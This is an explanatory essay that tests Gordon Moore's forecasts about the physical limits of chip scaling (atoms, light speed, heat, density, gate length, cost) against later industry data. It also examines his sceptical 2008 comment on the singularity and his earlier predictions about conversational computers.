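The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that a line 5 nanometres wide is only about 20 silicon atoms across, and that quantum effects start to dominate much below that width. If 5 nanometres is the limit, shrinking ends after about seven generations.

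| Dimension | Start | Floor | Generations | Date at 2 years each | Date at 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate insulator, Moore's 2005 count | 3 layers, 2005 | 1 layer | 4 | 2013 | 2017 |
| Gate insulator, Moore's 2007 count | 5 layers, 2007 | 1 layer | 5 | 2017 | 2022 |
| Line width, to 20 atoms | 65 nm, 2005 | 5 nm | about 7 | about 2019 | about 2027 |
| Line width, to the crystal's spacing | 65 nm, 2005 | 0.54 nm | about 13 | about 2032 | about 2045 |

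All four calculations assume that matter consists of atoms and that each generation multiplies lengths by 0.7, but they give dates from 2013 to 2045. The result depends on which dimension is chosen, how many atoms it is thought to need, and how long a generation lasts. Anyone can get an early end by choosing the insulator or a late one by choosing the spacing of the crystal. Moore had good reason to choose the insulator, since it was the part then giving engineers trouble, but it was also the part they could replace.

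The calculations are less sensitive to the starting size. An error of a factor of two in that size moves the date by only about two generations, or four years, because transistors shrink by the same proportion in each generation.

### The speed of light

The other limit that Moore took from Stephen Hawking, the speed of light, restricts how quickly the parts of a chip can work together. Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second. A 3-gigahertz processor runs three billion cycles a second, so light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle. A signal that has to make a round trip within one cycle can reach at most 5 centimetres away.

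Brooks uses a very large chip, 30 millimetres across, as his example. Light takes a tenth of a billionth of a second to cross it, which is almost a third of a cycle at 3 gigahertz. At 8.76 gigahertz, the highest clock speed he cites, the crossing takes most of a cycle, so one side of the chip has nearly moved on to its next step by the time its signal reaches the other side.

Real signals are slower because a wire takes time to charge. This time is proportional to the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), IBM's Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues showed that when everything on a chip shrinks by the same factor, a wire's resistance rises by that factor and its capacitance falls by it, so the charging time stays the same. Transistors therefore got faster with each generation while wires did not,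 and wires that had to cross a whole chip fell even further behind.

Engineers can work around much of this. When Gibbs asked in 1997 about keeping fast chips synchronised, Moore replied that designers could bring the clock signal onto the chip at many points and his colleagues did not seem very worried. Designers can also put the circuits that communicate most often next to each other.

Putting components closer together shortens the time signals take to travel between them, but the size of atoms eventually prevents this. The obvious way around the atomic limit is to make the chip larger, which means signals have farther to travel. However, the speed of light does not limit the number of components a huge chip could hold, provided that distant parts did not have to exchange signals within a single clock cycle.

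### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Heat was the first limit that computer buyers noticed, and it was not on Hawking's list. Dennard and colleagues had given the rules that kept it under control for about thirty years. Under these rules, engineers divide the voltages and every length in a transistor, including the insulator's thickness, by a factor κ, and multiply the concentration of added elements such as boron by κ. The electric fields inside the transistor then stay the same, so it behaves as before but is smaller and faster. Dennard's group checked this by building transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. The electrical curves of the two were very similar once the group had rescaled voltage and current by five, the ratio of the thicknesses.

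The rules matter because the energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to C × V², where C is its capacitance and V its voltage. Dividing both by κ divides the energy by κ³. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ for one generation, which multiplies lengths by about 0.7. The last column below shows what happens if engineers shrink the transistor and raise the clock speed by the same factor but keep the voltage constant.

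| Change over one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

When voltage falls as transistors shrink, a chip of the same area holds twice as many transistors and runs 40 per cent faster without giving off more heat. This is called Dennard scaling, and it kept component counts and computer speed rising together for a long time.

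The industry never followed the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s and then lowered it roughly in step with line width. Even so, power per unit area rose 30-fold over about two decades. Designers were doubling clock speed each generation, faster than the transistors themselves improved, by splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps. Moore told Gibbs that if chips kept growing in size and speed at the same voltage, power would rise about 40-fold in two generations, turning a 10-watt chip into a 400-watt one. Lowering the voltage had prevented this so far, he said, "but you can only go so far on that".

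The obstacle is a second kind of leakage, from source to drain through a transistor that should be off. A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the channel when the gate is off. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold raises this leakage tenfold in a transistor that switches off as sharply as physics allows, and somewhat less in real ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts can therefore raise the leakage up to about 2,000-fold.

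Shrinking the transistor does nothing to change those 60 millivolts, which depend on temperature. Dennard and colleagues saw this in 1974 and noted that, to make leakage follow their rules, one would have to divide the absolute temperature by κ as well. For a single generation that means cooling a chip from room temperature to about −59 °C, and they added that the cold would upset the other rules. Their warning had little practical effect for decades because transistors then had thresholds high enough to spare. A later paper that Dennard wrote with two colleagues in 1995 expected leakage of both kinds to stay fairly manageable until 2004, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*

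That date was about right. Horowitz and colleagues found that from the 130-nanometre generation onwards the supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all. In his 2003 keynote, Moore had guessed that the voltage would stop falling at around one volt, while admitting that he had been wrong about many earlier limits. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) attributes the end of Dennard scaling to two limits, the difficulty of going below one volt and leakage through the gate insulator. Hafnium removed most of the leakage through the gate, but the voltage still could not fall as it once had, because electrons at room temperature still leaked from source to drain.

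Designers can choose how much leakage to accept. A lower threshold makes a chip faster but leakier, and Horowitz and colleagues cite a result by Nose and Sakurai that a design is most efficient when leakage uses about 30 per cent as much power as switching. Once that balance is right, further speed takes a great deal of energy. Cooling also limits how much power a chip can use. According to the National Research Council, an air-cooled processor can give off at most about 130 watts, even with large metal heat sinks and fans. Moore told the audience in 2005 that an Intel colleague had plotted the power density of the company's processors and found that it was passing that of a nuclear reactor and on course to match that of the sun's surface within a few years. The plot helped persuade Intel to change direction.

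Sources differ slightly on the year in which processor speeds levelled off. *Computing beyond Moore's Law* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2004. Lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis show a ceiling of about 3 gigahertz from 2004 and put the practical limit since 2006 at around 4 gigahertz. The Shape of Code gives 2007. The year probably depends on whether one looks at voltages, typical processors or the fastest ones.

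Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used them to build several processors, or cores, side by side. The power a core uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where f is its clock speed. Suppose a core at half the clock speed can run on 70 per cent of the voltage. Two such cores do the same total work as one fast core, and use 2 × 0.7² × 0.5 = 0.49 times the power. This saving requires work that can be divided between the cores. A program in which each step needs the result of the previous one gains nothing from a second core. Brooks expects the benefit to fade for most uses as the number of cores keeps doubling.

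The number of components therefore kept growing after the speed of a single processor had nearly stopped rising. The size of atoms was only part of the reason speed stalled. It limited how thin the gate insulator could be, but temperature sets the minimum voltage and would do so even if silicon were infinitely divisible.

### What the atomic argument proves

Moore's argument from atoms assumes that a transistor must contain at least one atom and that each generation multiplies its length by the same fraction. If that fraction is 0.7, the length falls below the size of an atom after a finite number of generations, so shrinking at a steady rate must end. No new material can change this, because every material consists of atoms. The argument is sound, and it leaves a wide margin, because it allows a transistor one atom wide, far smaller than the 20-atom estimate permits.

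The atomic limit on transistor size does not by itself limit the total number of components in a computer, because manufacturers can make chips larger or stack several layers of transistors. Neither method could sustain a doubling every two years for long. A chip 3 centimetres wide whose area doubled that often would be 96 centimetres wide after 20 years, and light would need about ten cycles at 3 gigahertz to cross it. A stack that began with one layer would have 1,024 after the same period. Stacking would run into problems with heat sooner, as Brooks told a reader who raised the idea, because the inner layers have no surface of their own to cool. Both methods could still bring large gains before they reached these limits.

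Computers can also improve with a fixed number of transistors. A circuit built for one kind of calculation avoids much of the work a general-purpose processor does to fetch and decode instructions. Horowitz and colleagues write that restating a problem to need less computation can reduce the power required by orders of magnitude, more than any other method. Many machines can also work together on a problem if it can be divided into parts. How far such improvements can go depends on the problem and the ingenuity of designers, and the size of an atom does not determine when they will end.

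## How Moore's forecasts compare with what happened

### Limits that Moore expected too early

Moore openly acknowledged that he had often expected parts of chipmaking to stop improving sooner than they did. He once thought lines on a chip would never be much narrower than one micron, since that is only a couple of wavelengths of visible light. When chip makers switched to ultraviolet light, he moved the limit to a quarter of a micron. By the time he described these forecasts at the 2003 chip conference, the industry was mass-producing 90-nanometre chips and preparing to print lines a quarter of a wavelength wide.

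His early estimate that gate insulators thinner than about 100 nanometres would not work well was wrong by a larger factor. He also misjudged wafer size. In 1997 he told Gibbs he had convinced himself that wafers would never exceed 200 millimetres across. Manufacturers grew each silicon crystal hanging from a small seed, which could hold only a limited weight. A crystal 300 millimetres wide has 2.25 times the cross-section of a 200-millimetre one, so at the same weight it can be less than half as long. Moore expected the wider crystal to need thicker saw blades and thicker wafers too, and so to yield far fewer wafers. The suppliers solved the problem, and by 2005 Intel had 300-millimetre wafers. Moore guessed that the suppliers had learned to grip the crystal as it grew.

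He made similar mistakes about equipment prices and about stacking transistors. He remembered thinking a million-dollar printing machine would be too expensive for the industry, but prices passed $10 million and the machines' output rose with them. In Semiconductor Digest's mid-1990s interview *Moore's Law extended*, he said he had "a tough time envisioning" several layers of high-quality transistors. By 2023 makers of flash memory were stacking 232 layers of memory cells, though these don't need to switch as fast as a processor's transistors.

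Most of these cases come from Moore's own stories, and people looking back on a successful industry tend to remember the barriers that fell. Some of the limits he predicted held up better. In the mid-1990s he expected engineers to become unable to lower the supply voltage further "somewhere below a volt", and in 2003 he suspected the minimum was about one volt. In material from the VLSI Symposium (2026), Intel reports results for its 18A-P process from a processor circuit running at 0.75 volts. Moore's 2003 figure was too high by a quarter of a volt, but supply voltages, which had earlier fallen from 12 volts to 5, have changed little since 2003.

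The mid-1990s interview also came with a chart that extended Moore's law by 15 years, to processors with a billion transistors running at 10 gigahertz. This forecast was too optimistic about speed. Chips passed a billion transistors, but processors have not gone beyond 5 or 6 gigahertz, according to IEEE's *2023 IRDS Chairman's Editorial* (2023), which introduces a chip technology roadmap sponsored by the engineers' association.

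### Why the barrier kept moving

Moore's rule was that he could see two or three generations ahead, and that the barrier he saw there receded as the industry approached it. Someone in his position could easily expect a limit too soon. Engineers can measure the obstacles to a method they already use and work out when those obstacles will become serious. The remedy may be one of several untested ideas, most of which will fail, so a careful forecaster leaves them out. The forecaster therefore estimates only how long the present method will last.

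According to the roadmap's chairman, remedies go unnoticed because university research usually precedes the industry's needs by ten years or more, while companies concentrate on the next three to five. Researchers had proposed strained silicon and the FinFET long before anyone needed them. Strained silicon, in which a distorted crystal lets current flow more easily, went into production in 2003. The FinFET, a transistor whose channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides, followed in 2011.

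Competition also helped to push back the limit. Moore told the audience at the Computer History Museum in 2005 that each new generation made chips cheaper, so a company that fell behind had higher costs as well as slower products. Companies therefore worked hard on the next obstacle. According to Microprocessor Report, he said that the first decade had produced nine doublings instead of the ten he had predicted, and that the number of components had since doubled about every 21 months, slightly faster than his 1975 forecast.

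In the same conversation Mead reminded Moore of another of his sayings, that engineers are "always way too optimistic in the short run" but that technology eventually goes much further than they can foresee. Extreme ultraviolet light is an example. Its wavelength is about 13 nanometres, and nearly everything absorbs it, including air and glass. A machine that prints chips with it must therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors with more than 80 layers. In 1997 each mirror reflected only about 70 per cent of the light, so ten in a row would have delivered less than 3 per cent.

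Moore joked in the mid-1990s that extreme ultraviolet light was the most attractive option for replacing ordinary optical printing, "probably because we know the least about it". He estimated that the industry had nine years to put a successor into production. Chip makers began using extreme ultraviolet light in manufacturing in 2017, about twenty years later. In the meantime, they extended the use of 193-nanometre light, partly by exposing the same layer twice.

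Moore made his most accurate forecast in the 2003 keynote, where he described both this light and a transistor with a three-sided gate. He said the three-sided design might replace conventional transistors in about ten years, at around 30 nanometres. Intel switched to this design, the FinFET, eight years later, with gates 26 nanometres long, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 462 If Not a Node Then What* (2020). This forecast was much more accurate than the one about the one-micron line because Moore already knew the solution as well as the obstacle.

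However, engineers had predicted since 1989 that heat would stop clock speeds from rising, and in the early 2000s it did. Moore's mistaken predictions of limits are a reason to doubt the date predicted for the next one, but they do not show that no limit will ever be reached.

### Why "2 nanometres" is not a measurement

Comparing Moore's forecasts with today's chips means ignoring the names manufacturers give their processes. In 1994 the industry defined the number of each manufacturing generation, or node, as its half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in the most tightly packed layer. Soon afterwards chip makers began to shorten gates faster than anything else. The "130-nanometre" generation had 70-nanometre gates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*.

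Later, the names of chip generations overstated how much the chips had shrunk. Intel's "22-nanometre" chips of 2011 had a half-pitch of 40 nanometres, 26-nanometre gates and fins 8 nanometres wide. Companies kept multiplying the number in the name by roughly 0.7 for each generation, regardless of the actual dimensions. By the 1994 definition, the most advanced chips of 2023 belonged to about a 12-nanometre generation.

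The Belgian research centre imec expects the names of chip generations to reach 0.3 nanometres by 2038, when neighbouring gates will still be 39 nanometres apart in its plan. Because 0.3 nanometres is about the diameter of one silicon atom and less than the spacing of the silicon crystal, anyone who took the name literally would wrongly conclude that manufacturers were about to reach the limit Moore described.

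### Transistors per chip

The number of transistors on a chip followed Moore's 1975 forecast for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's P100 graphics processor had 15 billion in 2016, according to *Looking to the Future*. That is about 22.6 doublings in 45 years, or one every two years.

Part of this growth came from larger chips, but chips cannot get much larger. The P100 measured 610 square millimetres, and printing machines can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, only 1.4 times as much. A single chip can therefore gain many more transistors only if they are packed more densely.

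Manufacturers now get round this by joining several chips in one package. TSMC (2026), a Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms design, produces packages 5.5 times the area a machine can expose at once. For 2028 it plans one 14 times that area, with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. (Moore admitted in the mid-1990s that he had once thought making other firms' chips "the worst investment imaginable".) I-Connect007 reports that Intel wants to put a trillion transistors in a package by 2030. That would be about 67 times as many as the P100 had 14 years earlier, or one doubling every 28 months.

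### Density

Each generation of chips traditionally doubled the number of transistors per unit area. TSMC's 2-nanometre process (N2) went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025. It fits 15 per cent more transistors per unit area than its predecessor on chips that mix logic with memory, and up to 20 per cent more on logic alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. In their technical paper, TSMC's engineers describe this increase, together with gains in speed or power, as "a full node benefit". The target in IEEE's *More Moore* (2020) was at least 30 per cent less area per generation, which would raise density by more than 40 per cent.

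Intel's density was still doubling shortly before this. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* compares Intel's manufacturing processes by multiplying the height of a standard logic cell, the small block from which designers build circuits, by the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. For Intel's high-performance cells, the product fell from 24,400 square nanometres in Intel 7 to 12,000 in Intel 4 and 9,000 in 18A. The last step raised density by a third although the gate pitch stayed at 50 nanometres. Intel made the cells shorter and moved the wires that supply power to the back of the chip.

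Both N2 and 18A use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds each of several thin sheets of silicon on all four sides. This extends the idea behind the three-sided gate and gives the gate more control over the current. It has not restored the old rate of shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the dimensions that imec expects, from which one can estimate the density of logic:

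| Generation | Expected date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

If N2 dates from 2025, density grows a little more than threefold in 13 years, doubling about every seven and a half years. Doubling every two years would multiply it by about 90 over the same period. The estimate for A14 agrees with TSMC's announced gain of more than 20 per cent in logic density for its own A14 process.

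From A7 onwards, the plan probably depends on stacking a circuit's two types of transistor on top of each other. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published in September 2026, reports that a new way of connecting the lower transistors from behind raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45 to 85 per cent. A processor with billions of transistors needs nearly all of them to work, so the method is still far from ready for production.

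Memory has been shrinking more slowly than logic. Processors keep the data they need most often in static memory (SRAM). James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that SRAM cells were no smaller in TSMC's N3E process than in N5, the generation before. Sources disagree about N2, the next generation. *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the cell shrank from 0.021 to about 0.0175 square microns. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reports that the cell is still 0.021 square microns and attributes a 10 per cent gain in density to smaller circuits around the cells. Lapedus was reporting a later and more detailed presentation by TSMC, so the cell has probably stayed the same size for three generations.

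Most of the recent gains thus come from better layouts and new structures, and few from finer lines. Moore had dropped cleverness from his projection in 1975, but in the mid-1990s he predicted "the return of cleverness" once shrinking became too hard.

### Gate length

Gate length is the most direct test of Moore's argument from physics. If gates had kept shrinking by 30% every two years from Intel's 26 nanometres in 2011, they would have been about 2 nanometres long by 2025. IEEE's roadmap instead projects that they will level off at about 12 nanometres.

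The reason is that a short gate can turn off the current only if the silicon beneath it is very thin, and electrons move much less easily through a fin thinner than about 5 nanometres. Brooks put that width at about 20 silicon atoms. SemiWiki reports calculations that put the shortest practical gate at about 16 nanometres for a fin and 13 for a wire that the gate surrounds. The size of atoms limited the transistor, as Moore predicted, but through the thickness of the channel rather than the gate insulator he usually cited.

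The distance between gates also has a limit, because it has to fit one gate, one metal contact and the gap on either side of the contact. The 2020 roadmap set a minimum distance of 38 nanometres, with 12 for the gate and 14 for the contact, which leaves 6 for each gap. Narrower contacts have more electrical resistance, and narrower gaps increase the unwanted capacitance between gate and contact, which slows the transistor.

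These limits apply to useful products. *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024) describes research transistors that Intel has built with gates only 6 nanometres long. To use them in a product, Intel would still have to make billions of them on a chip at an acceptable cost.

### Cost per transistor

Moore estimated in 2003 that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to one five-millionth of a dollar in 35 years. At that rate, the price halved roughly every 19 months.

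Wafers now become more expensive with each generation but hold more transistors. If wafer cost rises by a factor of w and density by a factor of d, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of w / d. With N2's density gain of 15 per cent, a transistor gets cheaper only if a finished wafer costs less than 15 per cent more.

Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, projected that with each generation wafers would cost 13 per cent more and transistors 32 per cent less, according to New Electronics' *A question of scale*. Those figures imply that transistor density rises by about 66 per cent per generation (1.13 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.66). With N2's actual density gain and the same rise in wafer cost, transistors would be less than 2 per cent cheaper.

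TSMC's experience at 3 nanometres supports the same conclusion. The first version of its process needed several exposures to extreme ultraviolet light for some layers, which raised costs. The company then developed N3E, a cheaper but less dense version with fewer such layers. But manufacturers do not publish their cost per transistor, so it remains uncertain whether that cost is still falling.

### Scoring the later forecasts

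The earliest of the four forecasts comes from a mid-1990s interview, in which Moore repeated a suggestion that transistors would no longer work in ordinary circuits at about 0.05 micron (50 nanometres). A colleague expected the industry to reach that size in about 2017. The other three forecasts are Moore's own estimates, made in 2005, 2007 and 2015.

| Forecast | Transistors per chip | Density | Gate length | Cost per transistor |
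|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at 50 nm, about 2017 | Wrong: on the two-year trend in 2016 | Wrong: Intel later doubled it in one step | Wrong: 26 nm by 2011 | Probably wrong |
| Limit in 10 to 20 years, from 2005 | Right for one chip, wrong for a package | Right about a slowdown, late in the period | Right | Uncertain |
| Limit in 10 to 15 years, from 2007 | Too early | Slightly early | Right | Uncertain |
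| Law dying in "the next decade or so", from 2015 | Right for one chip, wrong for a package | Right, if the law means doubling every two years | Right | Uncertain |

The 50-nanometre limit was already in doubt by 2003, when Moore expected even conventional transistors to keep working down to about 30 nanometres. Moore's own later estimates were much more accurate, but they were also wide. His 2005 range covers a decade, so its accuracy is less impressive than it looks in the table. None of these estimates predicted a complete stop, and there hasn't been one.

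Moore's estimate of what would happen once density could no longer improve has held up less well. In the mid-1990s he thought larger chips alone would still double the number of transistors every four or five years. Single chips now have almost no room left to grow, though density has not completely stopped improving. On imec's figures, gains in chip size and density together would double the count only about every seven years.

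### Is Moore's law dead?

People in the industry still disagree about whether the law has ended. The chairman of IEEE's roadmap wrote in 2023 that the shrinking of features was "still progressing unabated" and that the next decade of shrinking was under control. The analyst Dan Hutcheson, in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law*, compares the belief that the law will soon hit a wall to a conspiracy theory that its followers never give up. He puts his own record on the law's survival at 38 to 0. In 1996 he and his father argued that the industry would change character when the cost of storing a bit began to rise permanently, and 21 years later he noted that this had not happened.

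By contrast, Brooks titled his essay on the subject *The End of Moore's Law*. Tom's Hardware describes the stalled gate pitch in imec's plan as "almost an admission that classical transistor scaling is running out of steam", though it concludes that the law survives because cells are still shrinking.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. The same IEEE editorial that calls scaling "unabated" also forecasts that gate length will level off and that there will be no room to shrink flat circuits after 2031. The two sides disagree mainly about what has to double, and how often. If the law means that a single piece of silicon holds twice as many transistors every two years, it has ended. If everything in a package counts as one chip, Intel's target for 2030 would keep growth fairly close to the old rate. However, such packages consume kilowatts of power, and combining chips does not make each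 transistor smaller.

Moore's 1965 article gives some support to counting packages, since it was about the cheapest way to make many components. One defect ruins a whole chip of one square centimetre, but if the manufacturer divides the same area into four chips, three of them still work. The four need 5 to 10 per cent more silicon because each has its own connections around the edge. Several small chips can still be cheaper than one large one, by the same reasoning as Moore's argument about yield. IEEE's editorial credits him with foreseeing the approach in 1965, and Intel tested it between 1992 and 1994.

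The interval is just as open to argument. Moore changed it himself in 1975, and in the mid-1990s he expected the slope to change again without the industry stopping. If any slower rate still counts as Moore's law, the law ends only when chips stop improving altogether. Moore used a stricter meaning in 2015 when he said the law was dying, since in the same interview he expected engineers to keep finding uses for the billions of transistors they already had.

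## What Moore said about machine intelligence and the singularity

Moore spoke about machine intelligence far less often than about chips, and usually because an interviewer had raised it. His best-known comment on the subject, about 90 words long, appeared in a survey that IEEE Spectrum ran with its June 2008 special report on the singularity. He was 79 and had been saying for a decade that the size of atoms would end Moore's law, but he cited the human body as his reason for doubting the singularity.

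### The 2008 survey

Glenn Zorpette, the report's editor, ridiculed the hope that people now alive could escape death by copying their minds into computers. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the IEEE Spectrum issue, he named Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for this hope and noticed that forecasters tended to predict dates early enough for them to benefit. But he also described the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and he thought a machine would eventually be conscious. The magazine invited articles from about half a dozen people, most of whom had not publicly taken a side. Vinge, who had taken one, wrote the last article.

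For the survey, IEEE Spectrum's special report printed a few sentences each from ten well-known people, most of them from the computer industry.

| Respondent | Background | View of the singularity | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | Computer models of thought | Possible, but doubtful for the next couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are far more complex than believers think |
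| Jeff Hawkins | Founder of Palm Computing | Never, if it means runaway growth | Intelligence depends largely on experience and training |
| John Casti | Computer simulation | On a sound footing | Only the timing is in question |
| T.J. Rodgers | Head of Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it | If it were there, people would have seen it by now |
| Eric Hahn | Software entrepreneur | None stated | Better health and education for people would achieve more |
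| Gordon Bell | Computer designer | Basically supports the idea | Cannot see the specific steps that would lead to it |
| Steven Pinker | Psychologist at Harvard | No reason at all to believe in it | Being able to imagine a future does not make it likely |
| Gordon Moore | Co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time | Humans have more than intellect |
| Jim Fruchterman | Social entrepreneur | Plausible | Expects a major shift in the pace of technology |
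| Esther Dyson | Investor | Interested in a different kind | It will come from biology, not machines |

Four of the ten respondents were sceptical of the singularity, Hofstadter thought it was centuries away if it came at all, three were sympathetic, and two talked mainly about something else. These counts are weak evidence of expert opinion, because the magazine picked the respondents and they were not all judging the same event. Casti took the singularity to mean the end of human dominance on Earth, Bell took it to mean computers that know everything people know and solve problems better than people do, and Fruchterman took it to mean only that technology would change much faster.

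Whether Hawkins rejected the singularity depends on how it is defined. He ruled out an exponential rise in intelligence caused by machines designing machines, but he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves and thought this might happen quickly. Vinge, in his 1993 paper, treated greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the singularity, so by that definition Hawkins accepted the most important part.

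The arguments also vary in quality. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he said people would have noticed if it existed. This is a poor objection to a predicted future event, unless he meant that astronomers should have seen signs of singularities on other planets. Pinker's argument was better. He listed jet packs, domed cities and other predictions from his childhood that never came true, and added that processing power alone does not solve every problem. That second point bears directly on Kurzweil's use of hardware trends. Only Fruchterman mentioned Moore's law by name. He thought futurists were much better at projecting such simple measures than at predicting social change.

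A scorecard elsewhere in the report had a similar labelling problem. It classed Nick Bostrom as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. Bostrom objected that the same scorecard correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033.

Nine years later, IEEE Spectrum asked ten people the more specific question of when computers would be as capable as the brain, and published their answers in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Moore was not among them, though his friend Carver Mead was. The economist Robin Hanson answered within about a century if engineers could copy the brain in software, and two to four centuries if they could not. Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017) gives Kurzweil's answer as 2029 and Brooks's as 50 to 100 years. The respondents disagreed as widely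 as those of 2008, but their answers can be compared because they were all estimating the date of roughly the same thing.

### Moore's answer

Moore began by calling himself a sceptic. He did not think "this kind of thing" was likely to happen, "at least for a long time", which leaves open that it might happen eventually. He did not say how long he meant.

Readers have overstated Moore's comment. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a 2010 Stanford University student essay, says Moore argues that the singularity is "unlikely ever to occur" because the human brain works in such a complex way. Moore was more cautious about timing, and he cited the complexity of a whole human being without discussing how the brain works.

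He then admitted, "And I don't know why I feel that way." He had never talked about chips like this. When he predicted trouble with the gate insulator, he could say how many layers of molecules it had left, but here he started with an intuition and then looked for reasons. The intuition of someone who had worked on chips for half a century deserves some attention, but Moore's intuitions about technical limits had often been too pessimistic, even in his own field.

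Moore reasoned that evolution had given people much more than intellectual ability, such as the ability to move their fingers and other parts of their bodies. He did not see how machines would close "that overall gap" and become as complex as people, even if engineers made them "intellectually more capable than humans".

This counts against the singularity only if machines must match people in everything, not just in thinking, before they can transform the world. Moore did not state that premise, and Good and Vinge would both have rejected it. In their accounts, superior intellect is enough to start the process, and Moore's last clause allows for that. He may have been granting it only for the sake of argument. But if he accepted that such machines could exist, he and the believers disagreed mainly about what would happen next.

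The objection also applies to only some of the routes to a singularity. Vinge wrote in the same report that people might "create or become" creatures of more than human intelligence. Two of his routes, connecting people closely to computers and improving the brain biologically, start from human beings, who already have hands. Moore's argument doesn't apply to Dyson's singularity either, because she expected it to come from biology.

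### Why Moore did not mention chips

In his comment, Moore did not mention atoms, the speed of light or the end of Moore's law, although he had discussed the atomic limit with Physics Today three months earlier.

Others in the report did criticise the singularity by arguing that growth cannot simply continue. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Nanowerk's announcement of the report summarised his argument as a complaint about baseless extrapolation. Hawkins wrote that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time at an exponential rate, and asked why intelligent machines should be an exception. Moore liked to say something very similar about exponentials, so he could easily have made the same point.

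The limits of chips would not have helped him much, however. John Horgan, a science writer and himself a sceptic, set out the usual estimate of the brain's computing power in the same issue. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses (the connections between its cells), and each handles ten signals a second, then it performs

10^15 × 10 = 10^16 operations per second,

or ten quadrillion. Horgan expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Moore's own dates for the end of shrinking were all later. If the estimate is right, Moore's law could have stopped exactly when he said it would and still have delivered the hardware.

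The estimate could also be far too low. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain probably also computes at scales above and below the synapse, for example through genes and hormones, so its true capacity might be many orders of magnitude greater. If it were a thousand times greater, computers would need ten more doublings, which would take 20 years at Moore's 1975 rate, and whether the doubling lasted that long would matter a good deal. The physical limit therefore matters only if the brain does much more computing than Horgan's figure implies, and Moore never gave his own estimate of the brain's capacity.

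In their 1997 interview, Gibbs also asked Moore whether machines with many processors could serve as a stopgap once the industry reached the limits of Moore's law. Moore replied that they were "an ultimate solution, actually", since several processors can do a lot more than one. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had found that most kinds of problem ran faster on such machines. But while a new generation of chips gives buyers more power for about the same money, the cost of adding processors rises in step with their number. Powerful computers could therefore still be built after Moore's law ended, but they would be expensive.

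### Earlier remarks on thinking machines

Eleven years before the survey, Moore was quite optimistic about computers understanding speech. He told Gibbs about a visit to Cambridge University, where researchers had him read a newspaper article aloud to a computer. The computer took about four times as long as he did and "did a pretty good job", although nobody had trained it on his voice or on an American accent. The program worked out which phrase would fit the sentence and offered two or three alternatives when it was unsure. Moore concluded that taking dictation and understanding speech might not be very far apart.

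He then said that an intelligent conversation with a computer might be more than ten years away, but he would bet that it would be possible "certainly within 50 years and probably within 20". Gibbs pointed out that linguists did not know how to give a computer the common knowledge that even simple language requires. Moore agreed that this was more of a software problem than a hardware one, but said that capable hardware gave researchers other ways of attacking it. He said that chess was a software problem too, and that it still took a very powerful computer to play it in a reasonable time.

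By 2017, twenty years after the interview, voice assistants on phones could answer simple questions but quickly lost track of the conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and let users speak to it the following year. Moore's likelier date was about five years too early, and his safe one was much too late. He was also right about the hardware. The systems that solved the problem learned from enormous amounts of text, which took far more computing power than anyone had in 1997, and their designers never had to write down the common knowledge that worried the linguists.

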